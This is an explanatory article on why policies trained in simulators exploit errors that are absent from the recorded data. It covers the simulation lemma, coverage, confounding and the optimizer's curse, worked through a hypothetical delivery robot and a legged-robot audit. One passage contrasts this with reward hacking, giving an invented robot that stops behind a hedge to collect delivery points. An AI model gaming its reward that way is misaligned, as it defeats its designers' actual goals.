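# Simulators that match recorded data but can be exploited by the policies trained in them

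## Simulators, recorded traces and policies

A simulator is a program that predicts how a system will respond to actions. Engineers use simulators to train the programs that control robots, cars and, more recently, software agents, because practice in the real system is slow and sometimes breaks things. In a hand-built simulator, programmers write down rules such as the laws of motion, and the program computes what follows from them. A learned simulator, also called a world model, is usually a neural network trained until its predictions match recordings of the system. Either kind can match its recordings well and still be wrong about behaviour that the recordings do not contain. A training algorithm that searches for high-scoring behaviour in the simulator will often settle on unrecorded behaviour that the simulator scores too highly, and this behaviour then does not score as highly in the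 real system. Researchers call this simulator exploitation, or model exploitation.

Learned simulators are the more obvious candidates for this problem. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, surveyed 200 works on them and concluded that current ones sample from patterns in their training data rather than solve for how a physical system evolves. But hand-built simulators also contain constants that somebody has to set from recordings. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a published world model of a four-legged robot, the ANYmal D, and built a physics model of it by hand. He chose the physics model's friction and three other constants by testing 108 combinations against recorded walks. When he replayed recorded commands in it, its predictions after half a second were still much better than a forecast that nothing would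 change, but after two seconds they were worse.

### A delivery robot and its careful driver

Suppose a company runs small delivery robots on city pavements. For some months, a careful driver steers one by remote control while the company records everything. The company then fits a simulator to the recordings and wants to use it to train a program that will drive the robot without her.

The company is invented, but its recordings would look much like real ones. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a project of the University of California, Los Angeles, and the firm Coco Robotics, uses remote-driving data of this kind. It reports that the logs contain mostly normal, straightforward driving and rarely show a robot recovering from a failure or near-failure, such as starting to drift off its path.

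The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, including the robot's position and speed, the kerbs and the people nearby. An *action* is a command to the robot, such as a speed and a steering angle. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. The company uses it to state its goal, giving points for a delivery and deducting them for delay or damage. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. The program the company wants is a policy. The driver also counts as one, and she is called the *logging policy* because her actions produced the recordings. A *trace* is one recorded sequence of states, actions and results from the *target system*, which here is the real robot in the real street.

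A *rollout* is a run of the simulator on its own predictions. The policy picks an action, the simulator predicts the next state, the policy picks an action for that predicted state, and so on. The *horizon* is the number of steps in a rollout, or the number of steps over which one adds up a policy's results. These two numbers can differ greatly. A food delivery robot has to travel a couple of miles to its destination, according to *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026), a paper on sidewalk navigation. At walking pace and ten commands a second, that is more than 20,000 steps. The world model that Singh audited runs for 100 steps at a time when a policy trains in it. The *value* of a policy is its expected total reward.

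In symbols, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the transition rule of the target system: the probability that state $s'$ follows when the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The simulator's version of this rule is $\hat{P}$. $R(s,a)$ is the reward and $\pi$ a policy. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value of $\pi$ in the target system is then

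$$J_P(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

and $J_{\hat P}(\pi)$ is the same quantity with the simulator supplying the states. The difference $J_{\hat P}(\pi)-J_P(\pi)$ is the *value gap*.

It helps to write the value in a second way, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from Edinburgh and Stanford, also uses. Let $d_P^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the *visit frequency* of a policy, meaning the share of its discounted time that it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$:

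$$d_P^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)\right],\qquad J_P(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d_P^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The transition rule enters the second formula only through the visit frequencies. So if the reward is the same in the simulator and on the street, the policy's value can differ between them only if the policy spends more or less time in some places in the simulator than it would on the street.

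### Why anyone trains in a simulator

The usual way to improve a policy on its reward is reinforcement learning, which is large-scale trial and error. In *World Model for Robot Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) note that doing this on physical robots is often slow and expensive, that the robot is difficult to reset after each attempt, and that the attempts may be unsafe. For example, a delivery robot learning to cross roads by trial and error would make some unsafe crossings.

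Training a policy in a learned simulator can save a lot of time. For each such policy in his first robot-level study, Singh ran 4,096 imagined robots for 100 steps, updated the policy, and repeated this 500 times, for a total of about 205 million steps. At 50 steps a second, one real ANYmal would need some 47 days of uninterrupted walking to take that many steps, while a laptop from 2017 took roughly two to three hours to simulate them and train the policy.

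Car makers now train driving policies in simulators that generate camera images. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy proposes a trajectory, the simulator moves the car along it, and the world model generates what the cameras would see next. In the published training method it cites, the world model stays frozen while the policy changes. This is convenient, but the world model's initial errors remain throughout training, so the policy has all that time to adapt to them.

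### Fitting the simulator and checking it

The standard way to fit a learned simulator is maximum likelihood, as *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing world models, notes in its background section. One chooses the network's parameters $\theta$ so that the recorded next states come out as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\theta}\sum_{t}\log \hat{P}_{\theta}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The sum runs over recorded steps, so it weights each situation by how often the driver met it and leaves out any she always avoided.

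Validation follows the ordinary practice of machine learning. Before fitting, the company sets some of the traces aside. After fitting, it asks the simulator to predict these and reports the average discrepancy, the *held-out error*. It should set aside whole trips and not scattered moments, because two neighbouring moments of one trip are nearly identical, and a simulator that had seen the first would get the second almost for free. This is easy to get wrong. The recording released with the ANYmal world model joins ten walks of 20 seconds end to end, and Singh found that its column for marking the end of a walk was zero throughout. As a result, 3.5% of the training windows that the released code cut from the file ran across the seam between two walks, which can carry held-out data into training. (He could measure no harm from it in this case.)

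A simulator's raw error is hard to interpret without a baseline. Singh's baseline was the forecast that the robot's state does not change. A simulator that does worse than this at some horizon has no skill at that horizon.

A low held-out error is also weaker evidence for a simulator when the held-out traces resemble the ones used to fit it. In the ANYmal file, the robot always trots on flat ground and never falls. Singh remarks that holding out one of the ten walks tests the simulator only on other speed and turning commands for the same gait. Similarly, the delivery company's held-out trips are all by the same careful driver.

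### One step, many steps, and the choice of actions

"Prediction error" can refer to several tests, which differ in the state the simulator starts from at each step and in where the actions come from.

| Test | State at each step | Action at each step | Can the recording check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | the recorded state | recorded | yes |
| Long rollout, open loop | the simulator's last prediction | recorded | yes |
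| Long rollout, closed loop | the simulator's last prediction | the policy's reaction to that prediction | only while the policy acts as the driver did |

Which simulator looks best changes between the first row and the second. Singh compared two ways of training the same network. One always started from true recorded states, and the other made the network predict eight steps in a row from its own output. The network trained only from true states had about 10% less error one step ahead, but twice the error of the other at 100 steps and five times at 368. In a rollout each prediction becomes the next input, so error over many steps depends on whether the network amplifies or damps its own small mistakes. A network that only ever saw true states was never trained on inputs containing those mistakes. Removing the smallest 30% of a network's weights had a similar effect, leaving 90% of its original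 skill one step ahead but 39% at 100 steps.

These results are for one robot with one gait, and the recordings came from another simulator, not from hardware. Even the better method was inaccurate. Over two seconds, in which the robot travelled 1.5 metres, its average error in the body's position was 0.51 metres, slightly worse than assuming constant velocity. Still, there is little reason to report only a one-step error when the policy will use the simulator for a hundred steps.

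The step from the second row to the third is the more serious one. In an *open-loop* test, the simulator receives the actions that the driver actually took. If its prediction drifts a little to the left, the next recorded action arrives regardless. In a *closed-loop* test, a policy sees the predicted state and responds to it, so the policy and the simulator can together move into situations that the recordings don't cover. *HelloWorld* (2026), which couples a driving world model to a separate driving policy, describes this as a central challenge: the policy acts on generated images, while the world model continues from its own generated past and from movements that no recorded car made. There is then no recorded outcome to compare with. The company can look up what followed when its driver slowed down at the corner, but not what would have followed had she sped up.

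The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" also describe tests of policies, which can cause confusion. In an open-loop test of a driving policy, the policy sees recorded images and the examiner compares the path it proposes with the path the human took. The proposed path has no effect on what happens next. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, describes open-loop testing as efficient, simple and based on real trajectories, but gives the lack of any interaction as its main defect. Open-loop and closed-loop scores do not reliably agree. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of driving models that fail at simple turns, cites earlier work in which the two kinds of score ranked planning programs differently on the same benchmark.

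Closed-loop simulation can still match real-world results. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that six versions of a driving policy ranked in the same order in a learned simulator as in real-vehicle tests for two faults, dangerous lane changes and late braking. The comparison covers only a few versions and was made by the developer. It also concerns using a simulator to compare policies, which is less demanding than using it to train them.

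### A wrong prediction is not a wrong goal

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delivery company's robot earns 20 points per delivery and loses one for every minute the trip takes. Its driver always takes the ramp at the corner, so the trip lasts ten minutes and is worth 10 points. Driving straight off the kerb would save two minutes, but she never did it, so no trace shows what happens. The simulator was fitted only to smooth rides and predicts another one, worth 12 points. In the street, the robot tips over half the time and scores −30 when it does, so the true value of the kerb route is −9. Training in the simulator selects this route, with a value gap of 21 points. The kerb route ranks above the ramp in the simulator but below it in the street, which is a *value inversion*. The held-out error doesn't reveal the inversion, because no held-out trip goes near the kerb.

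Singh found a similar problem with three simulators that he trained from the ten recorded walks. All three were accurate on held-out recordings. The policies trained in them had predicted returns of 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the original release of the world model. In his physics model of the robot, those three policies fell in every episode, while the policy trained in the original release fell in 10%. None of the 10,000 recorded rows contains a fall, and the three simulators almost never predicted one.

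This differs from *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward that does not reflect what its designers wanted. Suppose the company's reward counts a parcel as delivered once the robot is within five metres of the door, and the policy learns to stop behind the hedge. The simulator may have predicted the whole trip correctly. The real robot also stops behind the hedge and collects its 20 points, because the company wrote down the wrong goal. In the kerb example, the reward matched what the company wants, which is quick deliveries and upright robots, but the simulator was wrong about which actions would bring them.

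*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the two failures in parallel. Both require a pair of policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that two measures of value put in opposite orders. For reward hacking the transition rule stays fixed and two reward functions disagree. For model exploitation the reward stays fixed and two transition rules disagree:

$$J_{P}(\pi)>J_{P}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat P}(\pi')>J_{\hat P}(\pi).$$

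The paper also proves a formal link between a faulty goal and a faulty prediction, but in practice they need different repairs, and a trial in the target system can usually show which one is at fault. The company runs the policy in the street and adds up the reward using its original definition. If the total matches the simulator's forecast but customers are still unhappy, the goal is at fault. If the total falls short of the forecast, the prediction is at fault.

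The distinction between simulator errors and reward hacking is less clear when the simulator predicts the reward as well as the next state, which many do. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes a reward predictor among the usual parts of such a system, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that simulators which pair a transition model with a learned judge of outcomes inherit the errors of both. If the judge wrongly classifies a picture of a robot near a door as a completed delivery, the policy receives a false reward. This looks like reward hacking, but the company's definition of a delivery was right, and a person standing at the door would have seen that no delivery had been made. It therefore makes sense to count the judge as part of the simulator, and its errors as prediction errors.

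## Why accuracy on recorded traces does not carry over to a new policy

The kerb route and the policies that fell over in Singh's physics model both led into situations that were not in the recordings. The *simulation lemma* expresses the gap between a policy's value in the simulator and its real value as a sum of the simulator's one-step errors. Each error is weighted by how often the new policy meets it, regardless of how often the traces contain the situation where it occurs. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's 2002 work on how a learning program should explore an unfamiliar environment.

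### Deriving the value gap

The derivation here follows a proof by Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. Suppose that the simulator has the right reward and only its transition rule is wrong. Let $V(s)$ be the value of the policy $\pi$ from state $s$ onwards in the target system, and $\hat V(s)$ its value from there in the simulator. Each is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

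$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big],\qquad \hat V(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V(s')\Big].$$

Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the rewards. What remains is a difference between two averages, which use different transition rules and also different values. To separate these effects, one adds and subtracts $\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\hat V(s')$, which is the simulator's value averaged over the real next states. Writing $\Delta(s)$ for $\hat V(s)-V(s)$, this gives

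$$\Delta(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[e(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Delta(s')\Big],\qquad e(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\hat V(s').$$

The one-step error $e(s,a)$ measures how much better the predicted next state is than the real one, when the simulator's own values score both. The remaining term is the same gap one step later, at a state that the real system produced. One can apply the equation again to that later gap, and then to the one after it. Each round adds one more discounted one-step error, always at a state the policy reaches in the target system. Adding them all up gives

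$$J_{\hat P}(\pi)-J_P(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d_P^{\pi}(s,a)\,e(s,a).$$

This is an exact equality. The weights $d_P^{\pi}$ are the new policy's visit frequencies, and the logging policy does not appear anywhere.

To turn the equality into a bound, suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. No value can then exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so if the simulator sends some share of the probability to the wrong next states, the expected value changes by at most that share of $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The share is the *total variation distance* between the two predictions, $\mathrm{TV}(s,a)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)|$. Therefore

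$$\big|J_{\hat P}(\pi)-J_P(\pi)\big|\le\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_{s,a}d_P^{\pi}(s,a)\,\mathrm{TV}(s,a).$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice because a wrong transition can occur at every step, and each one can make all later rewards wrong. If the simulator also predicts the reward, its average reward error adds a term with only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. This is why *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats reward errors as less severe than transition errors.

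The proof also works with the simulator and the target system swapped. The weights are then the policy's visit frequencies inside the simulator. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses this version, while *Beyond Conservatism* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, uses the one with visits in the target system. Visits inside the simulator are easy to count, but we would still need to know how wrong the simulator is in the places visited. In both versions, the new policy determines the weights.

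The equality also shows that some prediction errors are harmless. If the simulator confuses two next states that have the same value, $e(s,a)$ is zero. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room with a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the images badly but gets the value of every policy right. So a high held-out error doesn't prove that a simulator is useless for training.

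### How much a small error can cost

The original lemma uses the worst error over all states and actions. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 100. If the simulator misplaces at most 1% of the probability in any step, the formula above allows a value gap of up to 99, which is almost no guarantee.

Lobel and Parr showed that this is too pessimistic. The usual proof in effect lets the simulator misplace a fresh 1% at every step, until it has misplaced more than all the probability there is. They instead tracked the share on which simulator and target system still agree, which after $t$ steps is at least $0.99^t$. With the reward known and $\epsilon$ for the largest misplaced share, their bound is

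$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)},$$

which comes to about 49.7 in this case.

They also proved that no smaller bound can hold in general, using an example with two states. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives none. In one version of the system, the rewarded state lasts forever. In the other, there is a small chance at each step of moving permanently to the unrewarded state. The rewarded state could represent a robot that receives 1 for every step it stays upright. Suppose the real robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step, and the simulator never predicts a fall. The simulator's next-state prediction is right 99% of the time while the robot is upright, but the policy's value in the simulator is 100 when the true value is about 50. The simulators that Singh trained on recordings without falls made this kind of error.

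The *Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* points out that the largest error over all states and actions is also hard to assess in practice.

### The coverage constant

What the delivery company can measure is its simulator's average error on held-out traces. Let $d_{\text{data}}(s,a)$ be the share of the traces that consists of state $s$ and action $a$. The *coverage constant* is the largest ratio between the new policy's frequency and this one:

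$$\kappa=\max_{s,a}\frac{d_P^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_{\text{data}}(s,a)}.$$

Since $d_P^{\pi}$ is nowhere more than $\kappa$ times $d_{\text{data}}$, the new policy's average error is at most $\kappa$ times the average error on the traces:

$$\sum_{s,a}d_P^{\pi}(s,a)\,\mathrm{TV}(s,a)\;\le\;\kappa\sum_{s,a}d_{\text{data}}(s,a)\,\mathrm{TV}(s,a).$$

Dann and colleagues require one $\kappa$ that works for every policy under consideration, because nobody knows in advance which policy the training will produce.

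If the traces come from the policy being evaluated, $\kappa$ is 1. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates this with a chain of states in which only one action is possible, so the data must match the policy. An older definition of coverage, which compares the frequencies separately at each time step, gives at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ for a long enough chain, or 100 with $\gamma=0.99$, even though the data still match the policy. The ratio of overall visit frequencies is 1 in this case, so the delivery simulator's held-out error is a fair guide to how the careful driver herself would do.

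The constant $\kappa$ can grow quickly when a policy departs from the logging policy several times in a row. Suppose at each of three successive corners the driver turns left on one trip in ten, and a new policy always turns left. The new policy then reaches the street after the third corner a thousand times as often as the driver did, so $\kappa$ is at least 1,000, even though the driver often made each individual turn.

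If the policy ever visits a state and action that the traces never contain, such as driving off the kerb, the ratio has a zero in its denominator. *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) sets the constant to infinity in this case. The bound then permits any value gap, and Dann and colleagues call the guarantee void. The simulator may still be accurate there, since a hand-built physics model can predict a drop that nobody recorded, but the reason to trust it would be the physics rather than the held-out error.

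The constant $\kappa$ is also a crude measure. It is infinite for a policy that spends 0.1% of its time in one unrecorded situation, even though, with $\gamma=0.99$, transition errors there could account for at most about a tenth of the largest possible value. For most real systems, nobody can compute $\kappa$, because the new policy's visit frequencies are unknown until it runs in the target system. The *Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the lemma without the ratio, which adds the simulator's error under the logging policy to a measure of how far the new policy's choices diverge from the logging policy's. This divergence is easier to estimate, but the bound is again weak when the two policies differ greatly.

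### A shortcut taken once in a thousand decisions

The effect appears even in a task with a single decision, where errors cannot compound over time. The policy chooses between a safe action and a shortcut, receives a reward and stops. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | True payment | Simulator's prediction | Share of the traces | Share under the optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
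| Safe action | 0.6 | 0.6 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Shortcut | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1% | 100% |

The simulator has no error on the safe action and an error of 0.9 on the shortcut. Its average error on the traces is $0.001\times0.9=0.0009$. It also closely estimates the logging policy's value, giving 0.6003 when the true value is 0.5994.

A policy optimised in the simulator always takes the shortcut, since 0.9 is more than 0.6. Its value in the simulator is 0.9 and its true value is 0, so the value gap is 0.9. The coverage constant is $1/0.001=1{,}000$, so the bound is $1{,}000 \times 0.0009 = 0.9$. The bound holds with equality here because the policy always takes the one action where the simulator is wrong.

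The company could have had 0.6 and gets nothing, so it loses 0.6, which is less than the value gap of 0.9. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from optimising in the wrong model is at most the sum of two value gaps, one for the truly best policy and one for the policy that looked best in the simulator. Here the two gaps are 0 and 0.9. The actual loss is less than their sum because the sum also includes the 0.3 that the simulator wrongly predicted the shortcut would gain over the safe action.

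The traces include the result of the action that the simulator gets wrong, but correcting this error would lower the average loss by only 0.0009, and a network of limited size may do better by using its capacity on the other 99.9% of decisions. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives a similar example with several steps. The logging policy almost never enters one region, so errors there have almost no effect on the fitting loss. The learned model assigns a reward of 20 to part of this region, where every true reward is negative, and the best policy in the model goes directly there.

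Ordinary validation can also easily miss the error. In a held-out set of 1,000 decisions, there is a $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, chance that the shortcut never occurs and the measured error is zero. If it occurs once, the average error is 0.0009, which most people would consider excellent.

How much worse a simulator performs in conditions its training data under-represents depends on the system. Dann and colleagues fitted simulators for five simulated machines to data that under-represented the conditions where the dynamics change sharply, such as ground contact and joint limits. For a pendulum, the prediction error was 0.178 in those conditions and 0.055 over the whole range of states and actions. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.235 and 0.232. So poor coverage doesn't always make a simulator much less accurate there, but testing on held-out samples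 of the same biased data would not have shown whether it had.

A simulator can be wrong in very few places and still fail. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang) describes a grid world where a row of obstacles separates the agent from a reward. There is one gap in the row, and the simulator wrongly shows it as blocked. This single error makes the simulator useless, because the agent still has to try the obstacles one by one in the real environment. Jiang proves that even if a simulator is wrong about just one state and action, the number of real trials needed can still grow with the number of states when nobody knows which pair is wrong. Unlike the shortcut, the gap is underrated by its simulator, so a policy trained there never goes to the gap and never discovers the mistake. The shortcut error is exposed by the first trial in the target system, because the policy takes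 the overrated route.

### Feedback can amplify a small difference

A policy can also leave the range of the traces without choosing any single command that looks unusual. It reacts to what it observes, and its reactions change what it observes next. A textbook example from control engineering shows how much this can matter. Åström and Murray (2008), in the chapter *Robust Performance* of their book *Feedback Systems*, compare two systems:

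$$P_1(s)=\frac{100}{s+1},\qquad P_2(s)=\frac{100}{(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2}.$$

These are *transfer functions*, which describe how an output responds to an input. Here $s$ stands for the rate of change, not a state. $P_1$ is shorthand for the equation $\dot y+y=100u$, where $u$ is the input and $y$ is the output. If we set the input to 1 and hold it there, the output rises smoothly towards 100. $P_2$ is the same system with two added lags of 0.025 seconds each, such as a slow motor might cause.

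JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a worked example from a control-engineering software project, compares two models whose open-loop responses to a constant input are barely distinguishable on a plot. It adds random noise to the response of one model, $P_1$, and finds that it would be very hard to tell which model fits the noisy data better. For any steady oscillating input, the models' outputs differ by at most 4.84 times the size of the input, while both models multiply a constant input by 100.

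Now suppose a controller uses *unit feedback*, setting the input to $u=r-y$, the target value $r$ minus the current output $y$. The output becomes $y=\frac{P}{1+P}\,r$. The system is stable if every solution $s_i$ of $1+P(s)=0$ has a negative real part, because each solution contributes a term that grows or shrinks like $e^{s_i t}$.

For $P_1$ the equation is $s+101=0$. Its only solution is $-101$, so disturbances die out within a few hundredths of a second. For $P_2$ the equation is

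$$(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2+100=0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s^3+81s^2+1680s+161{,}600=0.$$

The roots of a cubic $s^3+as^2+bs+c$ with positive coefficients all have negative real parts exactly when $ab>c$ (the Routh–Hurwitz criterion). Here $ab=81\times1680=136{,}080$, which is less than $c=161{,}600$, so the system is unstable. Two of the roots are about $1.5\pm43.9i$, so the output oscillates about seven times a second and the oscillations double in size roughly every half second. At this frequency, the two lags delay the effect of each correction by about a quarter of a cycle, and the gradual response that $P_2$ shares with $P_1$ delays it by nearly another quarter. The correction therefore takes effect about half a cycle late and pushes the output the wrong way.

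If $P_1$ is the simulator and $P_2$ the real machine, whether the missing lags matter depends on the policy. If $k$ replaces 100, the loop around $P_2$ is stable for $k$ below about 84. JuliaControl notes that a gentler controller, which multiplies the difference between target and output by 0.2, keeps $P_2$ well under control. But training in $P_1$ does not favor the gentler controller, because in $P_1$ a stronger reaction always gives a smaller error and a faster response. The gentler controller leaves a steady error of about 5% of the target value, compared with about 1% for unit feedback.

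Feedback can also hide a large difference between two systems. Åström and Murray compare $100/(s+1)$ with $100/(s-1)$. With a constant input, the second system's output grows without limit, but under unit feedback the two behave almost identically, with closed-loop poles at $-101$ and $-99$. An open-loop test would reject a simulator that would have served this controller well. The Vinnicombe metric, which control engineers use to compare systems under feedback, runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.02 for this pair. For $P_1$ and $P_2$, JuliaControl and *Examples of Distance and Stability* both calculate 0.89, although Åström and Murray print 0.98. Either value is high enough to be a clear warning, but calculating it requires a model of the real machine.

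### When the log leaves out the driver's reasons

The simulation lemma assumes that the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next. Real logs often fall short of this. Suppose that the delivery driver can see on her live video when the pavement is icy, but the company stores only position, speed and commands. She drives slowly on icy days and fast on dry ones. These invented figures give the share of trips on which the robot slips:

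| | Dry days (80%) | Icy days (20%) | In the log | If driven this way every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2% | 40% | 2% | 9.6% |
| Slow | 1% | 10% | 10% | 2.8% |

The log contains fast trips only from dry days and slow trips only from icy ones. A simulator fitted to it predicts that slow trips end in a slip five times as often as fast ones. A policy trained in this simulator will drive fast every day and slip on 9.6% of its trips, while driving slowly every day would reduce this to 2.8%. The simulator correctly reproduces the association between slow driving and slipping, but the training algorithm treats slow driving as the cause.

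Statisticians call the ice a *confounder*, because it affects both the action and the result. If $u$ now stands for the missing information, a simulator fitted to the log learns

$$\sum_u P(u\mid s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a,u),\qquad\text{but the new policy needs}\qquad\sum_u P(u\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,u).$$

In the formula on the left, the choice of action carries information about the ice, because the driver could see the ice. The formula on the right applies to a policy that cannot see the ice, because its choice of speed does not depend on the ice.

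More recordings of the same driver will not fix this, because the simulator already predicts them perfectly. The problem can't be detected from the coverage constant either. Fast trips make up 80% of the log, so $\kappa$, computed from the recorded variables, is only $1/0.8=1.25$ for a policy that always drives fast. Recording the temperature of the pavement would help, as would choosing the speed at random on some trips where a slip would do no damage. Random choice makes the speed independent of the ice, so the two formulas then agree.

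A learned simulator can also discard information that the log does contain. Many compress each observation into a short summary, and two situations that look equivalent under the logging policy may get the same summary. Delgrange and colleagues give an example where a policy nearly always reaches a state in which one action gives a reward of 2. With a small probability $\epsilon$ it reaches another state, where the same action gives a reward of $-2/\epsilon$. The logging policy hardly ever tries this action, so the two states have almost the same value under that policy and the model merges them. If the action then gives a reward of 2 in a few trials, the policy switches to it in both states. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and no discounting, the reward is 2 on 99% of attempts and −200 on the rest, for an average of −0.02.

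### When other people react to the new policy

So far the target system has followed a fixed rule $P$. If it includes other people, their behaviour is part of $P$, and they may behave differently once the policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*, about the statistical models that governments used to choose economic policy. In the data of earlier decades, for example, higher inflation had gone together with lower unemployment. A model fitted to those data implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the relation depended on what people expected under the old policy. Once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they set wages and prices accordingly, and the gain in employment disappears.

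The target system's transition rule now depends on the policy, so in the lemma's notation the system would be $P_\pi$. The traces come from the rule that held under the logging policy, so a simulator that has learned that rule perfectly can still mispredict transitions under the new policy, even for states and actions that the traces cover well.

In the simplest driving simulators that replay recorded traffic, every other car and pedestrian follows its recorded path whatever the simulated car does. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the replayed car behind may drive into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. The policy then receives a penalty for being careful. These simulators can also make risky driving look safe, which is more dangerous. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let the recorded car merge, the replayed driver leaves the same gap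 even when the simulated car approaches much faster or cuts in from another angle. The policy can then learn that pushing in is safe.

Simulated road users that respond to the car remove the crudest of these errors, provided they respond as real people would. They do not by themselves solve the problem Lucas described, which develops over weeks rather than within a single scene. Suppose the delivery company's new policy always stops for pedestrians, while the human driver used to edge forward until they let her pass. At first, people wait for the robot as they did for her. When they notice that it always gives way, more of them walk in front of it, and its trips take longer. A pedestrian model fitted to the driver's recordings can therefore predict people's behavior accurately in the first week but not in the third month. Retraining on recordings of the new policy would capture the new habits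 only after people have formed them.

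## How optimisation finds a simulator's errors

The simulation lemma gives the value gap of a policy chosen in advance. A training algorithm instead chooses a policy by its score in the simulator, so it favours policies whose value the simulator overestimates. The chosen policy can therefore have a much larger value gap than a typical one.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose the delivery company has ten candidate policies, each worth exactly 10 points a trip on the street. The simulator scores each policy with an independent random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. Any one score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the company picks the policy with the highest score, and the highest of ten scores is usually too high. On average it is about 11.5, so the company should expect the chosen policy to score about 1.5 points a trip lower on the street than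 in the simulator.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected overestimate depends only on the size of the errors and the number of options. It is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 options. A standard formula, given in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), yields about 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The overestimate grows slowly, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives about 6.4 for ten billion options.

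The overestimate does not depend on the errors being normal. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that needs only unbiased scores. Let $w$ be the policy with the highest score and $b$ the policy that is truly best. Then

$$J_{\hat P}(w)-J_P(w)\;\ge\;J_{\hat P}(w)-J_P(b)\;\ge\;J_{\hat P}(b)-J_P(b).$$

The first step holds because $b$ is worth at least as much as $w$, and the second because $w$ scores at least as high as $b$. The last expression is the error on one fixed policy, which averages zero. So the winner's value gap averages zero or more.

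It is easy to undercount the candidates, because every saved version of a policy is one. If the company tries ten training settings with five random seeds each, saves 20 versions from every run and keeps the version with the highest score overall, it has chosen from 1,000. These candidates are not independent, because versions saved from one run pass through much the same situations and the simulator makes much the same errors on them. Errors that all candidates share do not favour any of them. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each as likely to be overrated as underrated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winner has a 75% chance of being overrated, because only one of the two estimates has to be too high. If the errors are always the same for both, the chance is 50% and the winner's estimate is right on average.

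Real differences between the options also reduce the overestimate, because the choice then depends more on true value and less on estimation error. For three options with equal true values, the expected overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. Smith and Winkler published these figures in a 2007 correction, because a simulation error had made the original paper's figures for unequal options too low.

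### When the overestimate leads to a bad choice

In the first example, the company lost nothing by choosing the overrated policy, because all ten were equally good, but its forecast was wrong. Choosing by a noisy score can even work well. Suppose the true values of 1,000 policies and the simulator's errors both have a standard deviation of 1 point. The top-scoring policy then scores about 4.6 points above the average policy. Roughly half of that lead is error, and the other 2.3 points are real.

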